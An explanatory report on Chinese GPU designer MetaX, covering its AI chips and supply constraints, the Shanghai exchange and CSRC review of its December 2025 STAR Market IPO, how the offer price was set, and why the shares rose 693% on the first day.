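# MetaX's 2025 STAR Market listing and the China Securities Regulatory Commission

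## What is MetaX, and what does it make?

MetaX (沐曦), in full MetaX Integrated Circuits (Shanghai) Co., Ltd., designs graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel and that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its shares began trading on 17 December 2025 on the STAR Market, the board that the Shanghai Stock Exchange opened in 2019 for science and technology companies. In its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, MetaX sold 40.1 million new shares at 104.66 yuan (CNY) each, or roughly CNY 4.2 billion before costs, according to its listing announcement of 16 December, *首次公开发行股票科创板上市公告书* (2025). The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, had to register the offering before the company could sell any shares. MetaX was still making losses when it listed. Its shares closed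 the first day 693% above the offer price.

### What an AI GPU does

A computer's central processor works through a few streams of instructions very fast. In a GPU, a fairly simple control section decodes an instruction, and many arithmetic units apply it at once to different pieces of data. That suits video games, because drawing a scene takes a great deal of matrix arithmetic, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. In its draft prospectus of June 2025, *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, MetaX distinguishes graphics GPUs from general-purpose GPUs, which lack the drawing hardware and have extra instructions for vectors and matrices. Nearly everything MetaX sells is a general-purpose GPU, either on a separate card or inside a server.

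Such chips are used for two kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly run huge amounts of data through a model, measure its error and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. In inference, the finished model answers users' questions, and its parameters stay fixed. Training a large model takes a whole cluster of chips working on one job. Inference can run on far fewer, and the total computing it needs depends on how many people use the model. Chinese designers mostly started with inference, which is less technically demanding, and in 2025 MetaX still said that Chinese chips had replaced foreign ones in training only to a limited extent.

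Either job depends on more than raw speed, measured in operations per second. A model with 100 billion parameters fills 200 gigabytes (GB) in the FP16 format (16-bit floating point), which uses two bytes per parameter. MetaX's C500 chip has 64 GB of memory, so the model needs at least four C500s. The chips must fetch parameters from memory again for each new word they produce, and if memory bandwidth (the rate at which data reaches the processor) is too low, the arithmetic units sit idle. This is why such chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and package beside the processor. The four chips must also exchange intermediate results, so a slow link between them delays the whole job. A shorter format such as FP8 halves the data but is less precise. How much of the hardware's capacity a programmer can use also depends on the software.

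### Founders and backers

Chen Weiliang, Peng Li and Yang Jian founded MetaX in September 2020. All three came from the Shanghai arm of AMD, an American company and Nvidia's main rival in GPUs. Chen had been a senior director there, and Peng and Yang had been corporate fellows, according to Huajin Securities' *沐曦股份（688802.SH）* (2025). Peng specialises in chip architecture, and Yang in graphics and the software for high-performance computing. Chen, who had spent more than thirteen years at AMD, is MetaX's chairman and general manager. Before the IPO he controlled 22.94% of the company, both directly and through two partnerships that hold shares for staff.

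The other shareholders are a mixture of private and state-backed investors. The private investors MetaX lists include funds of the venture capital firms Sequoia China, Matrix Partners China and Lightspeed China, and the investor Ge Weidong. Before the IPO, Ge held 3.98% directly and his firm Chaos Investment held another 3.50%. State-backed holders included a fund from Shanghai's Pudong district (2.68%), the China Structural Reform Fund (1.96%) and the China Internet Investment Fund (1.09%). The National AI Industry Investment Fund and an investment arm of China Telecom, also state-backed, bought shares in the IPO that MetaX had reserved for strategic investors.

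### The chips

MetaX has four product series. The table takes specifications from the draft prospectus and production status from MetaX's *2026年半年度报告* (2026), its report for the first half of 2026. "Mixed" means that the chip handles several number formats but the company doesn't list them all.

| Chip | Purpose | Number formats | Memory | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xisi N100 | Inference for image recognition; video conversion | Mixed | 16 GB HBM2e | In mass production since April 2023 |
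| Xisi N260 | Inference for language models, in workstations and small servers | Mixed | 64 GB HBM2e | Released |
| Xisi N300 | Inference for language models, also in data centres | Mixed | HBM3 | In the product range; still in development in June 2025 |
| Xiyun C500 | Training and inference | Mixed | 64 GB HBM2e | In mass production since February 2024 |
| Xiyun C550 | As C500, with denser computing power | Mixed | 64 GB HBM2e | Released |
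| Xiyun C600 | Training and inference | Mixed, with new FP8 matrix instructions | HBM3e | In mass production since May 2026 |
| Xiyun C700 | Training and scientific computing | – | – | In development |
| Xisuo X200, X300 | Scientific computing | Full range of precisions | High-bandwidth, "very large" capacity | Released |
| Xicai G100 | Graphics: cloud gaming, animation, design | – | – | In development |

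In 2024, MetaX earned 97% of its main business revenue from cards with C-series chips and servers containing those cards, and less than 1% from the N series. The N100 mattered mostly because it gave the young company its first experience of a full cycle of design, manufacture and sale. The C500 was MetaX's first chip to sell in volume, and by the end of March 2025 the company had sold more than 25,000 GPUs in total.

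MetaX sent the design for its successor, the C600, out for trial manufacture in October 2024, presented the chip at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 and reached mass production in May 2026. The process took nineteen months, compared with fifteen for the N100. In June the company said that volume sales of the C600 had begun, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). The third-generation C700 is much further off. By the end of June 2026 MetaX had spent CNY 352 million of a planned CNY 2.04 billion on it. The company had spent more on graphics, CNY 652 million of a planned CNY 1.1 billion, but had no graphics chip on the market yet.

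### How fast are they?

It is hard to tell from MetaX's own documents how its chips compare with foreign ones. The product tables in the draft prospectus cover architecture, memory and links but omit operations per second, so a reader cannot compare the speed of a C500 or C600 with that of an Nvidia chip. MetaX also wrote in the prospectus that its products had reached the level of mainstream high-end foreign processors of the same type, but in the risk section it wrote that it remained far behind Nvidia and AMD in several respects, including product performance. Both statements are weak evidence, because a company has a commercial motive to flatter its products and a legal motive to emphasize its risks.

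MetaX's most specific results are for clusters. It reports that about a thousand of its cards trained a model with 128 billion parameters at a scaling efficiency of about 95%, meaning they did the work of about 950 cards that lost no speed from being linked. It also reports that real training jobs used 60–80% of the chips' theoretical peak speed, and that one thousand-card run lasted more than 14 days without a fault. These would be good results for any cluster, but the first two are ratios, and a slow chip can score well on both. Without the chips' peak speed, nobody can use these ratios to compare them with Nvidia's.

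There is little independent evidence of how well MetaX's chips perform. MetaX attributes its claims of leading performance to tests by national laboratories, computing centres and research institutes, but does not name them. The C500 passed a performance evaluation at a national AI test base for the power industry, and the C600 passed a state assessment of security and reliability rather than speed. MetaX reports both passes but gives no scores. Tsinghua University and other institutes worked with MetaX on a model of magnetic materials and trained it on a thousand-card cluster, which is a fair sign that the chips work at this scale. There still seems to be no independent speed test, with published scores, that compares a MetaX chip with a named Nvidia chip.

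### Links and software

Li (2026) argued in *Beyond H100*, an article for the trade paper DIGITIMES, that matching the speed of high-end chips is no longer enough for Chinese GPU makers, which must also offer links, software and working clusters. MetaX has its own link and software products.

MetaXLink connects cards to each other. It replaces PCIe, the standard connection inside a computer, which is too slow for chips that constantly exchange results. Each C500-generation chip has seven MetaXLink ports, enough to connect eight cards so that each has a direct link to every other. Larger groups use switches or more complex layouts. The largest group was 64 cards in mid-2025, and a year later MetaX put it at 128. Beyond that size, a cluster grows by adding servers over a network.

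The software problem is largely that developers are used to CUDA, the platform for programming GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2006. Most AI software now depends on CUDA, which has more than six million developers, according to MetaX's draft prospectus. A customer who switches to another chip may have to rewrite and retest years of work. MetaX's alternative is MXMACA, a software stack with four layers. From bottom to top, they are drivers, programming languages and compilers, libraries of ready-made mathematical and communication routines, and AI frameworks and applications.

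MXMACA imitates CUDA's programming interface, the set of commands that a programmer writes, but MetaX's chips have their own instruction set. Developers therefore have to recompile the source code of an Nvidia program with MetaX's tools before it can run on a C500. MetaX says that this takes few changes to the code, that MXMACA supports more than 6,000 CUDA applications and that over 1,000 AI models already run on it, including DeepSeek-V4. These are the company's own counts, and the figure of 6,000 had already appeared in the draft prospectus a year earlier. Code tuned by hand for Nvidia's hardware is likely to need more work. MetaX attributes its losses partly to the strict testing and software adaptation that large customers require before they buy, which suggests that switching can take work.

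### Who makes the chips?

MetaX is a fabless company, meaning that it designs and sells chips but owns no chip factory. Outside foundries produce the silicon wafers, packaging firms turn these into finished chips, board makers mount the chips on cards, and another supplier provides the HBM. The draft prospectus identifies the most important of these firms only by code letters. "Company D", which supplied wafers and processing, accounted for 36% of MetaX's purchases in 2024, and "Company A", which supplied HBM, for 30%. In the first quarter of 2025, Company D was no longer among the five largest suppliers. MetaX may have lost access to a foreign foundry, or it may already have had enough wafers, since it built up strategic stocks during 2024.

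US export controls limit the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which sends Chinese customers to domestic designers such as MetaX, but they also limit which chips those designers can have made. MetaX says US measures stop the world's leading foundries from producing advanced chips for Chinese companies, and in its listing announcement it said US policy was already restricting its access to advanced foundries and to HBM. It also relies on ultimately foreign suppliers for some ready-made circuit blocks and for electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to lay out a chip. Losing those suppliers would hurt the next generation of chips more than current production. MetaX's advance payments to suppliers, which stood at CNY 2.2 billion at the end of June 2026, are one sign of the pressure. It could lose some of this money if suppliers fail to deliver.

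The C600 is meant to free MetaX from foreign suppliers. MetaX says that it makes the chip with an "all-domestic process", and a stockbroker's report, *WAIC 2025 聚焦多种大模型、AI 算力芯片和服务器* (2025), describes a Chinese supply chain covering design, manufacturing, packaging and testing. That list omits memory, the part most open to doubt. The C600 needs HBM3e memory, and outsiders cannot check where it comes from because the suppliers are identified only by code letters. For the company as a whole, MetaX claims only some progress in finding Chinese sources for wafers, packaging, memory, design tools and circuit blocks, and it still lists foundry capacity and materials as restricted. It also says that good circuit design can make up for performance lost to an older manufacturing process, which amounts to admitting such a loss.

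### Market share

MetaX is a small supplier in a very large market. Its Chinese competitors include Cambricon, Hygon and Huawei's chip arm, HiSilicon. It also competes with Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame, and the four companies are nicknamed China's "four little dragons" of GPUs. The research firm TrendForce expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026.

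MetaX's share of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 was roughly 0.5% or 1.1%, depending on which estimate of the market's size is used. The summary of its annual report gives revenue of CNY 1.644 billion for the year (MetaX, 2026). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan, cited in MetaX's half-year report, puts the market at CNY 303.9 billion, which gives a share of about 0.5%. The draft prospectus used another firm's forecast of CNY 153 billion, which gives about 1.1%. Both shares are approximate because MetaX's revenue includes whole servers that contain other companies' parts.

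## How did the exchange and the CSRC clear the listing?

The Shanghai Stock Exchange examined MetaX's application for 116 days before its listing committee approved it, and the CSRC registered the offering 19 days later. Both followed China's registration system, in which the exchange checks whether a company qualifies and has disclosed enough for investors to judge it, and the CSRC then decides whether the company may sell shares. The system began on the STAR Market in 2019, and regulators extended it to the main boards in 2023. Under the older approval system, officials also judged whether a company was a good enough investment for the public.

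### From sponsor to registration

A company that wants to list first hires a sponsor, a securities firm that prepares the application, vouches for it and usually sells the shares. MetaX hired Huatai United Securities. The sponsor begins by training the company's directors and managers in the duties of a listed company, under the supervision of the CSRC's local office. MetaX filed the papers for this stage on 12 January 2025, as Xu Xiaochun (2025) reported for Lanjing News, and the regulator registered them three days later. In its recommendation letter, Huatai United named Zou Mianwen and Sun Qi as the two bankers responsible for the case and guaranteed that the letter was true, accurate and complete. A Huatai subsidiary also bought shares in the offering that it cannot sell for 24 months, so the group had its own money at risk.

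The company then files its application with the exchange, which has five working days to accept or reject it. If the exchange accepts, it publishes the draft prospectus and sends its first written questions within twenty working days. The company answers together with its sponsor, lawyers and auditors, and the exchange publishes the replies. Reviewers use the questions to make a company rewrite its disclosure. MetaX's competitor Enflame received its questions on 11 February 2026, and its reply appeared 64 days later. Enflame marked every resulting change to its prospectus in a separate typeface.

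Once the reviewers have no more questions, the listing committee, a panel that includes outside experts, meets the company's representatives and decides whether the company satisfies the conditions. The exchange then sends its opinion to the CSRC, which has twenty working days to register or refuse the offering. These steps follow the exchange's review rules and the CSRC's Order 205 of 2023, the IPO registration measures that MetaX cites in its offering announcement. The exchange and the CSRC together have three months from accepting the application to reach their decisions. The time the company spends on replies does not count towards this limit, but the exchange caps that time at a further three months.

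Registration certifies little about the company. On the opening page of its draft prospectus, MetaX had to declare that no decision by the CSRC or the exchange guarantees the truth, accuracy or completeness of its documents, or amounts to a judgement on its profitability or its value as an investment. It also had to declare any claim to the contrary false. In its four-clause approval, which MetaX reproduces in its listing announcement, the CSRC consents to the registration, tells MetaX to sell the shares as its prospectus and offering plan describe, limits the consent to twelve months, and requires MetaX to report any major event to the exchange until the sale is over. The approval doesn't mention chips, losses or the share price. If the prospectus were false, the company would be liable, and its directors and sponsor could be too.

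### Which listing standard did MetaX use?

An ordinary applicant to the STAR Market chooses one of five listing standards. Companies with unequal voting rights and some companies incorporated abroad have separate standards. Each standard combines a minimum expected market value with other tests, and the minimum is higher when the financial requirements are looser.

| Standard | Minimum expected value | Other tests |
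|---|---|---|
| First | CNY 1 billion | Profit in each of the last two years, at least CNY 50 million in total; or profit in the last year and revenue of at least CNY 100 million |
| Second | CNY 1.5 billion | Revenue of at least CNY 200 million in the last year; research spending of at least 15% of revenue over three years |
| Third | CNY 2 billion | Revenue of at least CNY 300 million in the last year; net operating cash inflow of at least CNY 100 million over three years |
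| Fourth | CNY 3 billion | Revenue of at least CNY 300 million in the last year |
| Fifth | CNY 4 billion | No revenue or profit test; a product with a large market, early results and any state approval it needs |

MetaX states in its listing announcement that it chose the fourth listing standard. Some press reports wrongly implied that it used the fifth, which is open to companies with no revenue. MetaX's 2024 revenue of CNY 743 million was about two and a half times the fourth standard's minimum. At the offer price the company was worth CNY 41.9 billion, about fourteen times the minimum value, and it would have met the value test at any price above roughly CNY 7.50 a share.

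MetaX could not have used the first standard, because it had never made an annual profit, or the third, because its operations had consumed cash every year. It would probably have qualified under the second, since its research spending was still 62% of revenue in 2025. But it could not meet the fourth standard until its 2024 accounts, because its 2023 revenue was only CNY 53 million. MetaX became a joint-stock company, the legal form it needed for a listing, on 27 December 2024, near the end of the first year in which its revenue was high enough.

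### The 2025 reforms and the growth tier

When MetaX began preparing to list, official policy was not especially favourable to loss-making companies. In April 2024 the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued capital market guidelines that called for strict control over who may list, according to PwC's guide to the listing rules, *聚焦中国资本市场* (2025). The CSRC changed direction for technology companies on 18 June 2025, twelve days before MetaX's draft prospectus appeared, with a package of STAR Market reforms known as "1+6".

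The "1" is the growth tier, a group within the STAR Market for companies that are unprofitable when they list. Among the six other measures, the CSRC opened the fifth standard to AI companies, which may have caused the mistake about MetaX's route. It also created a pre-review channel, which lets some technology companies have the exchange examine their documents privately before they formally apply.

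MetaX joined the growth tier on its first day of trading. The tier labels companies and adds risk warnings, but its shares trade on the same market as the rest of the board. To buy them, individuals must meet the STAR Market's general conditions of CNY 500,000 in assets and two years of trading experience. Before their first trade in any growth-tier share, ordinary investors must also sign a risk disclosure form, and their broker must explain the risks. The form does not limit how much they can buy or what they can pay.

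A company that lists under the new rules leaves the tier once it meets the profit tests of the first standard. MetaX's revenue is already far above CNY 100 million, so one full year of profit would be enough, provided the profit did not depend on non-recurring items such as subsidies. In the summary of its 2025 annual report, MetaX still reported that it was unprofitable at listing and had not made a profit since.

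MetaX would have been eligible without the reforms, because the fourth standard dates from the board's opening in 2019. The reforms mattered more as a signal to exchange staff, sponsors and investors that the CSRC again wanted loss-making technology companies to list.

### The timeline

| Date | Step | Days since acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2025 | MetaX files for pre-listing training | – |
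| 30 April 2025 | Board approves the IPO | – |
| 30 June 2025 | Exchange accepts the application and publishes the draft prospectus | 0 |
| 24 October 2025 | Listing committee approves | 116 |
| 12 November 2025 | CSRC registers the IPO (approval no. 2507) | 135 |
| 5 December 2025 | Investors subscribe | 158 |
| 17 December 2025 | Trading begins | 170 |

The exchange publishes a draft prospectus when it accepts an application, and MetaX's appeared on 30 June, so it must have accepted the application that day. The exchange also had to approve the shares for trading separately, which it did after the CSRC registered the offering. MetaX reconfirmed the CSRC approval number and the size of the offering in a notice to shareholders in June 2026.

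### What did the reviewers ask?

The exchange's written questions to chip companies cover similar ground. Reviewers asked CXMT, China's largest maker of computer memory, about control of the company, its products and competitors, losses and forecasts, sales model, customers and revenue, and costs and margins. The first heading in Enflame's reply is also products and competition. The listing committee meets at the end of this process, so its questions are a good guide to what still worried the reviewers. The committee asked MetaX two questions, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's monthly newsletter, *植德资本市场业务通讯* (2025).

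One question was about MetaX's strategy of making its products compatible with Nvidia's CUDA. The committee asked the company to explain the advantages and disadvantages of this approach, given the different technical routes of GPU makers, the competition, international trade conditions and its progress with different groups of customers. It also asked about the risks and how MetaX would respond to them. The question is central to MetaX's business because Nvidia decides how CUDA develops, and a company that imitates the interface has to follow those changes.

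The other was about customers' unpaid bills. The committee asked why they had grown so much and why some were overdue. It also asked about "back-to-back" clauses in some sales contracts, which generally let a buyer wait to pay its supplier until its own customer has paid. These clauses make it less certain when, or whether, the supplier will get its money. The committee therefore asked whether MetaX had recorded the revenue in line with accounting standards, and required both the sponsor and the auditor to give an opinion.

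The exchange publishes the committee's questions but not the answers given at the meeting, though MetaX addressed the same subjects in its filings. Customers owed MetaX CNY 37 million at the end of 2023 and CNY 479 million a year later. MetaX attributes the rise to the start of volume sales, and the figures support this for 2024, when revenue grew fourteenfold and receivables thirteenfold. They support it less well for the first quarter of 2025, when receivables reached CNY 615 million, almost twice that quarter's revenue. Growth also doesn't explain why some bills were overdue. When MetaX listed in December, some large customers still hadn't paid everything they had owed in March.

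The issue was unlikely to affect MetaX's eligibility. MetaX would have had to remove 60% of its 2024 revenue, or roughly every sale that customers had not yet paid for, to fall below the CNY 300 million threshold.

The committee did not ask MetaX directly about its losses or when they would end. It was tougher on OnMicro, a Beijing radio-chip designer it reviewed the same month, asking whether that company could grow and stay in business. In its listing announcement, MetaX blames its losses on large customers' long testing, the late start of Chinese GPU makers in a market that foreign companies dominated, heavy research spending and the cost of shares granted to staff. MetaX also had to discuss in its prospectus whether and when it might make a profit, and give the assumptions behind its forecast. It warns that these assumptions are speculative and that investors should not treat the forecast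 as a promise.

Supply came up at the meeting only through the reference to international trade conditions. Huatai United's *关于沐曦集成电路（上海）股份有限公司2025年度持续督导跟踪报告* (2026), the sponsor's first follow-up report after the listing, gives MetaX's answer on trade conditions, which is that it began moving to domestic suppliers early. That is only partly reassuring, because MetaX was still reporting limits on foundries and HBM when it listed.

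### Was the review fast-tracked?

The review was not unusually fast by the legal limits. MetaX waited 135 days from acceptance to registration, 43 days longer than the three months the exchange and the CSRC are allowed together. If they kept to that limit, at least 43 of the days did not count toward it, such as those MetaX spent on its replies. The CSRC's part was quicker, taking at most 13 of the 20 working days it is allowed.

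Other chip companies had similar waits. Shenghe Jingwei, which packages chips, waited 117 days from acceptance to committee approval, one day more than MetaX, according to the dates in Wallstreetcn's *The first in the Year of the Horse! Shenghe Jingwei IPO approved* (2026). Moore Threads, whose application the exchange accepted on the same day as MetaX's, waited 88 days. CXMT passed the committee on 27 May 2026, according to Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026), 148 days after it published its replies from the pre-review stage. The CSRC approved its registration 16 days later, according to China Daily's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026). MetaX's 19 days for the same step were therefore not unusual, and OnMicro and another chip designer, UX, both received committee and CSRC approval within October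 2025.

Regulators move faster than they did for MetaX when they want to hurry a review. In June 2020, SMIC, China's largest chip foundry, went from acceptance to committee approval in 18 days.

These comparisons show that MetaX got no better treatment than its peers, but because nearly all the companies in them make or package chips, they can't show whether regulators were moving the whole industry along faster than other applicants. There is some reason to think reviews had sped up. On the day of Moore Threads' approval, *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again* (Niu, 2025) quoted market observers who said the exchange had become markedly more efficient since the "1+6" reforms.

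There is no sign that MetaX used a special channel. The exchange issued the working rules for its pre-review channel only on 13 July 2025, two weeks after it had accepted MetaX's application. CXMT did use that channel, as the title of its published replies shows. Less formal priority is harder to rule out, because in April 2024 the CSRC promised a "green channel" for companies that achieve breakthroughs in key technologies, and it does not need to announce which applicants benefit.

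Other evidence besides speed suggests that industrial policy played a part in the approval. MetaX's draft prospectus presented the listing as a contribution to China's independence in computing, which it called urgent, and state-backed funds were among the company's shareholders. Caixin's *China’s MetaX Wins IPO Nod as AI Chipmakers Race to Go Public* (2025) noted that approval came despite deep losses and increasingly complex US sanctions. When the same committee approved CXMT seven months later, Dong Shaopeng, a researcher at Renmin University's Chongyang Institute, told Global Times that the result combined policy guidance, the industry's efforts and support from the financial system.

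The procedure can be seen as ordinary because MetaX met a six-year-old standard by a wide margin and went through every stage within the usual limits. Both accounts are largely right, because industrial policy is part of the ordinary procedure. Order 205 requires the CSRC to consider from the start of a review whether an applicant fits national industrial policy and the purpose of the board. In 2025, a Chinese designer of AI chips fit both very well. That probably made approval much more likely, but MetaX still had to complete every step.

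## Why did the shares rise 693% on the first day, and what has happened since?

MetaX sold its shares at CNY 104.66, and they closed their first day at CNY 829.90. The bidding system gave institutions little reason to offer what they thought the shares were worth, and only 4.53% of the company's shares could be traded that day. Two days after MetaX fixed its price, Moore Threads' shares had also more than quintupled on their debut. Since MetaX's first day, the supply of tradable shares has grown slowly, and most holders cannot sell until 2027 or 2028.

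### How did institutional bids set the price?

In a STAR Market offering of this kind, professional investors bid first, and the company and its underwriter then set one price for everyone. MetaX and Huatai United took bids on 2 December 2025. MetaX reported in its offering announcement two days later that 288 institutions had bid for 7,962 funds and accounts, at prices from CNY 11.16 to CNY 164.00.

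MetaX and its underwriter discarded the bids of six ineligible accounts and then the highest-priced 3% of the remaining demand, which removed every bid above CNY 112.68. They calculated the median and weighted average of all the remaining bids, and of those from a group that included mutual funds, pension funds and insurers. The lowest of these four figures, CNY 111.34, became the benchmark. The bidding rules MetaX had published in November allowed a price up to 30% above the benchmark, or about CNY 144.74. MetaX and its underwriter set the price at CNY 104.66, 6% below the benchmark.

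The bids were very close together. The median for each type of institution lay between CNY 110.56 and CNY 112.55, and only two of the 7,721 remaining accounts bid less than the final price. Accounts got no shares if they bid too high or below the final price, so the safest bid was one close to everybody else's. The similar bids therefore probably don't mean that the institutions agreed on what MetaX was worth. Bidders paid nothing until they knew how many shares they would get. Together they asked for 57.2 billion shares, 2,228 times the number first set aside for institutions and 143 times the number in the whole company.

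The amount MetaX wanted to raise also seems to have influenced the offer price. It planned to spend CNY 3.904 billion on three chip development projects, and the offering raised CNY 3.899 billion after costs of CNY 298 million. A price of about CNY 104.77 would have covered the plan exactly. MetaX lists its funding needs among several factors behind the price, but the close match suggests that it and Huatai United largely set the price by working backwards from the sum needed.

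### Was the offer price low?

MetaX had no profit, so it could not publish a price-to-earnings ratio. Instead, it used the price-to-sales ratio (market value divided by annual revenue) to compare itself with six listed chip designers. The last row of the table adds the same ratio at MetaX's first-day close.

| Company | Market value as a multiple of 2024 revenue |
|---|---|
| Cambricon | 477.07 |
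| Loongson | 105.08 |
| Jingjia Micro | 81.00 |
| Hygon | 53.93 |
| Nvidia | 33.50 |
| AMD | 13.88 |
| Average of the six | 127.41 |
| MetaX at the offer price | 56.35 |
| MetaX at the first-day close | 447 |

MetaX pointed out that its ratio was below the average, and at 56.35 it was less than half the average. But Cambricon raises the average considerably, and the other five average about 57.5, almost the same as MetaX. The offer price was therefore ordinary for the group, unless investors thought Cambricon was the right comparison.

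On the first day, investors apparently valued MetaX at about the same multiple of 2024 revenue as Cambricon. At Cambricon's ratio, a MetaX share would have been worth about CNY 886, and the price peaked that morning at about CNY 895. The match may be partly luck, since Cambricon's ratio dates from 2 December and its share price moved afterwards. Revenue for 2024 was also out of date for a company growing this fast. In its listing announcement, MetaX forecast 2025 revenue of CNY 1.5–1.98 billion, so the offer price valued the company at 21 to 28 times forecast revenue. The first-day close still valued it at about 202 times the revenue it eventually reported for 2025.

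### Who got the shares?

| Group | Shares | Part of the offering | Tradable on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic investors | 7,605,419 | 18.97% | 0 |
| Institutions | 22,829,081 | 56.93% | 8,473,473 |
| Public lottery | 9,665,500 | 24.10% | 9,665,500 |
| Total | 40,100,000 | 100% | 18,138,973 |

Strategic investors agree in advance to buy shares at whatever price the bidding sets and to hold them for a fixed period, known as a lock-up. The National AI Industry Investment Fund, China Telecom's investment arm Tianyi Capital and a Huatai subsidiary each invested CNY 100 million. The other companies were Infore Group (CNY 90 million), the materials maker Hangzhou Greenda (CNY 80 million), and four that invested CNY 60 million each, including Shenzhen Sankuai, part of the delivery company Meituan. A fund for 112 MetaX managers and employees bought another CNY 86 million of shares.

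MetaX favoured institutions that agreed to stricter lock-ups. An institution could lock up 65% of its shares for nine months, 40% for six months or 15% for six months. Mutual funds, insurers and similar investors that chose the 65% option received at least three times as large a fraction of their order as those that chose the 40% option, and at least nine times as large as those that chose the 15% option. About 94% of the institutional shares went to accounts that had chosen the 65% option.

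Other investors could enter a lottery if they held at least CNY 10,000 in Shanghai shares. Each CNY 5,000 of holdings gave them one ticket for 500 shares, up to twelve tickets. Xu Meihui, in *China's MetaX debuts as homegrown GPU makers rush to market*, put the success rate at roughly 0.033%, or one ticket in 3,000. An investor with all twelve tickets therefore had about a 0.4% chance of winning.

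Some reports put public demand at about 3,000 times the supply and others at more than 4,000 times. Both can be right because the supply changed. MetaX first set aside 6.4 million shares for the public, but demand was more than 100 times that number, so the rules required it to move another 3.25 million from the institutions' allocation. The odds of getting shares imply that the public applied for about 29 billion, which is roughly 3,000 times the final number and 4,500 times the original one.

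Neither multiple is good evidence of how much people wanted to own MetaX, because tickets were free and winners paid only after the draw. The shares from a winning ticket cost CNY 52,330 and were worth CNY 362,620 more at the first day's close, so the average gain across all tickets was about CNY 120. Some winners still failed to pay, and Huatai United had to buy their 20,349 shares at the offer price. By the close, it had a paper gain of almost CNY 15 million on them.

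### The first day of trading

The shares opened at CNY 700 on 17 December, 569% above the offer price. *Chinese AI Chipmaker MetaX Skyrockets in Shanghai Stock Market Debut* (Dou, 2025) reported a mid-morning peak 755% above the offer price and a close of CNY 829.90. About four-fifths of the day's gain was already in the opening price, which the exchange sets by matching orders placed before trading starts. By the close, investors who bought at the open had gained 19%, while those who bought at the peak had lost 7%.

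At the close, the whole company was worth about CNY 332 billion. That value was based on the trading price of the float, the shares that investors could buy and sell, which were worth about CNY 15 billion. The other 95% of the shares were valued at the same price, but no one could sell them.

At the close of the first day, the 40.1 million new shares were worth CNY 29 billion more than investors had paid for them, a gain of nearly seven times the CNY 4.2 billion that MetaX raised. That gain went to the people and institutions that received shares in the offering. MetaX could clearly have raised much more than it did, but not an extra CNY 29 billion, because it could hardly have sold all 40.1 million shares at a price that buyers paid for only a fraction of them.

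### What caused the jump?

The offer price explains only part of the gain. If MetaX and Huatai United had charged the most the rules allowed, CNY 144.74, the shares would still have closed 473% higher. The close was also five times the highest institutional bid. The bidding system probably matters more than the decision to price 6% below the benchmark, because the ceiling depended on the bids and bidders had good reason to bid close to one another.

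A shortage of tradable shares did much to raise the price. Normally, when a share price jumps, some existing owners sell, which slows the rise. MetaX's founders, early investors and strategic investors could not sell. Short selling was allowed from the first day, but the small float limited how many shares sceptics could borrow to sell.

The float was small partly by design. STAR Market rules normally require a company to sell at least 25% of its shares to the public, but only 10% if its share capital exceeds CNY 400 million. MetaX had share capital of CNY 400.1 million and sold 10.02%, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The rules also required institutions to lock up at least 40% of their shares, and the reward for long lock-ups led them to lock up 63%. If they had locked up only the minimum, about 23.4 million shares could have traded on the first day instead of 18.1 million. Rules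 meant to discourage quick resale therefore probably made the first-day jump bigger.

The lack of a price limit mattered less than it might seem. STAR Market shares can normally move by no more than 20% a day, but new shares have no limit for their first five trading days. Under the 20% limit, MetaX's shares would have needed twelve trading days to reach CNY 829.90. The slower rise might have given buyers time to reconsider, but it wouldn't have brought in more sellers.

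Timing helps explain why people were willing to pay CNY 830. Institutions bid on 2 December, before Moore Threads had begun trading. By 17 December, Moore Threads' shares were 525% above their offer price, a gain that MetaX's buyers could see but the institutions could not have seen when they bid. An industry source told Xu that investors' appetite for chip stocks had grown towards the end of the year. Moore Threads had closed its first day up 425%, which suggests that most of MetaX's gain came from conditions the two companies shared. But because both are chip companies that listed in the same month, comparing them can't show how much of the gain was due to the offering rules and how much to enthusiasm for chips.

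Individual investors probably contributed to the first-day rise, but the lottery figures make the evidence for this look stronger than it is. To buy in the market, individuals had to spend real money and meet the STAR Market's wealth and experience conditions. The filings do not break down the first day's buyers by type.

### Was the price justified?

Those who defended the high share prices of Chinese chip companies cited growth prospects and geopolitics. According to a Reuters report carried by The Standard, the stockbroker Guotai Haitong Securities argued that AI chipmaking had "huge growth potential" as China sought self-sufficiency amid geopolitical tension. Frost & Sullivan forecast that China's AI chip market would grow from CNY 142.5 billion in 2024 to CNY 1.34 trillion in 2029.

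Even that forecast does not easily support the first-day price. Bernstein Research estimated MetaX's share of the Chinese market in 2024 at about 1%. If MetaX kept that share until 2029, its revenue that year would be about CNY 13 billion, and buyers on 17 December valued the company at roughly 25 times that amount. To bring the ratio down to five, MetaX would need about 5% of the market, against competitors that include Huawei and Cambricon. This is possible, particularly if US controls keep Nvidia out, but buyers paid as if it were likely.

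Reuters also reported that some investors were worried about stretched valuations. The day before trading began, MetaX itself warned investors not to blindly follow the crowd into newly listed shares. Another industry insider told Xu that being the "first" or "second" GPU company to list mattered little, and that products and execution would decide the outcome in the long run.

MetaX's business has since improved. It made a net profit of CNY 612 million in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's GPU Sector Advances in First Half* (2026). That makes the optimists' case stronger than it was in December 2025, but the worries about valuation were reasonable, because the company's first-day value was about 270 times its annualized 2026 first-half profit.

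### When can the other shareholders sell?

The table gives the lock-up expiry dates from MetaX's filings. The percentages are calculated assuming the total stays at 400.1 million shares.

| Date | Shares released | Holders | Float afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | 18,138,973 | Lottery winners and institutions | 4.53% |
| 17 June 2026 | 389,622 | Institutions with six-month lock-ups | 4.63% |
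| 17 September 2026 | 13,965,986 | Institutions with nine-month lock-ups | 8.12% |
| About 17 December 2026 | 10,919,241 | Strategic and some early investors | 10.85% |
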